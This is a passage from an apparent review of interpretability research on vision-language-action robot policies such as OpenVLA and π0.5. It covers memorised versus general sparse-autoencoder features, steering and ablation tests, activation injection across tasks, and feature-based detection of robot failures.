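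s = −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04ℓ

With the home-position feature's numbers, this gives a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.27, so the same statistics would count as memorised in LIBERO and general in DROID. A different formula may be reasonable for DROID, because high coverage is harder to reach in such a varied collection, but it means the percentages aren't on the same scale. The LIBERO-Goal figure also comes from a different model.

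A comparison within DROID avoids both problems. As fine-tuning continued, features in one backbone layer appeared in fewer episodes and stayed active for longer, but the median probability of being general hardly changed, from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a way of fine-tuning that protects what the backbone has already learned. In the paper's words, these results only "weakly suggest" that its measures track how general a model is.

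### Whether memorised features mean anything

Memorised features can still be interpretable. Swann and colleagues matched 95 of 120 randomly sampled features to a visible state or event, and their formula classifies about nine in ten or more of all features as memorised. Most memorised features must therefore respond to something people can describe, often a particular scene.

Some features labelled "memorised" are also less narrow than the label suggests. One DROID feature responds most strongly to a robot grasping chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds, more weakly, to chess boards elsewhere. If the recordings contain only one office with a chess set, a chess feature and an office feature will look almost the same, so the label depends as much on the recordings as on the network.

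A feature specific to one scene could still be important to the policy. If the bowl always stands in the same place in a certain kitchen, the policy can recognise the kitchen and repeat the demonstrated movement without locating the bowl, which would work until someone moved it. *LIBERO-PRO*, a 2025 benchmark, found such failures in VLAs, whose success rates could fall from above 90% to nearly zero after systematic changes to the scene. This doesn't show that memorised features cause the failures. One could test that by ablating the features specific to one scene and checking whether the policy fails there but still works elsewhere. Swann and colleagues don't report this test.

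Some of the features they counted can't affect the robot. Their averages include the last layer of π0.5's backbone, where steering had exactly zero effect on the arm's movement. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the model discards this layer's output before it produces an action.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that the high share of memorised features comes from the method. Averaging all the patches and words, they say, mixes together the scene, the instruction and the coming action, and nobody tested the hand-written feature names on new episodes. They trained their autoencoders on each patch and word separately and chose names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name had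 to be true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, both in the episodes used to choose it and in new ones.

Under this rule, at most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features per task suite (about 0.4%) kept a name on new starting positions. That is no higher than the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues classed as general in the same model. The two figures measure different things, since a feature without a name may respond to something general that isn't on the list. The rule is also lenient in that a feature can keep its name while missing 95% of the cases the name describes. Ahmed and colleagues show that OpenVLA has features with reliable names, which neither its individual neurons nor an untrained copy had, but they don't show that most features are general.

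### Turning features up and turning them off

Swann and colleagues tested two general features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction v to the activations while the robot works:

y′ = y + αv

Here α sets the strength of the added feature. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Adding it in three LIBERO tasks made the arm move over the object and hover there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the arm pushed the basket out of the way.

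Both effects match the labels, but the researchers say that many other features with clear labels had little or no predictable effect. Steering with memorised features sometimes made the arm drift in one direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a memorised movement. The researchers give no success rates for these tests.

A label can also accurately describe when a feature is active but not what happens when the feature is turned up. Ahmed and colleagues set named features to a high value while the robot worked. For twelve of fourteen motion features in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, however, turning up a feature that was reliably active before the arm moved in the +x direction lowered the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. Turning up random features gave a share of 48%.

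Steering shows what happens when a feature is stronger than usual, while ablation tests whether the policy needs the feature. Jin and colleagues ran the most systematic ablation tests. They first reduced each gripper path to straight lines joined at a few points, which mark moments when the motion changes, and grouped the moments that recurred across episodes of a task. They then looked for features that spiked or switched on or off at those moments, set the best-scoring ones to zero one at a time, and let the robot carry out whole tasks. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

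| Where the feature is | Best-scoring features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The OpenVLA result is good evidence that the policy uses these features, but it doesn't confirm what they are for, because success fell by almost the same amount on tasks not used to select them. In the CoinRun agent, by contrast, removing the buzzsaw feature left deaths from enemies almost unchanged.

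Zeroing single features in the π0.5 backbone made almost no difference, although Swann and colleagues changed the arm's behaviour by strengthening features in the same part of the network. The two groups trained separate autoencoders, so they may not have tested the same features. Or the backbone may hold the same information in several features, so that removing one does no harm but greatly strengthening one still changes what the arm does. In the action expert, zeroing a single feature could ruin the policy, but zeroing features chosen only for being highly active also ruined it.

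Success rates can also hide an effect. When Jin and colleagues amplified two features in the action expert, one of which they had picked at random, the robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher and still completed every trial.

### Movements injected from another task

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, argue that steering one feature can't show whether a policy looks for an object or goes to the place where the object used to be. If a bowl is in the same spot in every demonstration, a feature that responds to the bowl and one that responds to the spot will be active at the same times, and strengthening either will send the arm to the same place. The two explanations predict different movements only if the bowl is moved from that spot.

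To separate them, Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully carried out task A. Then they gave it task B in another scene and, at each time step, overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

activations in B at step t ← activations in A at step t

If a policy's activations represented "pick up the cup", the robot should look for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a path, the arm should repeat its movements from task A.

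They measured the outcome by comparing directions of movement. Cosine similarity is 1 when two movements have the same direction and −1 when they are opposite, so they calculated

Δ = cos(injected movement, movement in A) − cos(injected movement, movement in B)

They excluded near-ties, where Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05, and measured how often Δ was above 0.05 in the rest. For π0.5, the figure was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes (the paper calls this a share of episodes, but its formula counts steps). The robot completed task B in only 2.6% of those episodes. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

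The rate averaged 52.1% for a model called SmolVLA and 57.0% for another, GR00T N1.5, but it varied widely within each. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when the researchers replaced activations in the action expert and 25.6% when they replaced those in the vision-language part, where the arm mostly stalled. In GR00T, the rate ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% between groups of tasks, and the overall rate fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the gripper's velocity instead.

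Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies fail when objects move because they hold a movement program tied to fixed coordinates, but the injection result is weak evidence for this. In π0.5, they replaced the activations for every upcoming action in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. After that point, the new scene has almost no way to influence the movement. Even a policy that found the cup by sight every time would have to turn the cup's position into a movement before the end of the network, so overwriting its last layers would also make the arm repeat the old movement.

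The researchers' test on a real robot arm shows the difference between memorised and general features. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the arm, recorded its activations, moved the target object 10 to 15 cm and injected the recorded activations back into the policy. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, and closed on empty air if nothing was there. Without the injection, the same policy went to the object in its new position. So the recorded activations contained a fixed destination, but the policy normally computed that destination from its visual input, at least for shifts of this size.

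A more informative test would inject activations at an earlier stage, where the policy could still combine them with the new scene. The maze experiment with the cheese channels did something similar halfway through the network. One could also repeat the steering tests after moving the object. If adding feature 128 then made the arm hover over the bowl's new position, the policy would have to be using the bowl's location in the current image.

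Grant and colleagues also found that a policy can contain information it barely uses. Using the late layers of each model, a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

### Features that accompany failures

Two recent studies sort features by whether the robot succeeds. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) study a failure they call state hallucination, in which the robot carries on as if it had done something it hasn't. For example, the gripper closes on empty air and the arm then moves to the basket without the object. In their examples of such failures, the policy gave more weight to parts of the background and less to the gripper and the target object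 than it did in successful attempts.

To find the features involved, they divided each image into regions, such as the gripper, the object and the background, and averaged each feature's activation within each region. They took its highest value during each attempt and averaged these over three groups of attempts: failures with hallucination (H), other failures (F) and clean successes (S). The score for a feature in a region is

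score = H − ½(S + F)

For example, if the averages are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. This score can't show whether a feature is a cause or a consequence of the failure. A feature that responds to the sight of a closed, empty gripper would score highly, because Lee and colleagues define the failure partly by that sight.

They retrained each policy to keep five of the hallucination features weak and five success features strong, rather than ablating the features. OpenVLA's hallucination rate fell from 70% to 44%, and its success rate rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, hallucination fell from 40% to 23%, and success rose from 42% to 54%.

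The method clearly improved these policies, but retraining changes much more than ten features. The hallucination features might be weaker afterwards because the robot now closes its empty gripper less often. Lee and colleagues show that the choice of features matters, since the average hallucination rate was 45.8% instead of 33.5% when they chose features without using the regions. They don't report retraining a policy to suppress five random features, which would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

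Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to raise an alarm when an attempt is going wrong. For π0.5 in simulation, the alarm caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts. An alarm based on all the activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. On a real robot, the main version's results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

They turned features up to check that the policy responds to them but didn't ablate any, so they haven't shown that the features behind an alarm caused the failure. The explanations that came with the alarms were also often wrong. A language model wrote them from the record of active features, and for OpenVLA it named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A feature can therefore be a reliable warning sign even when its label doesn't explain what went wrong.
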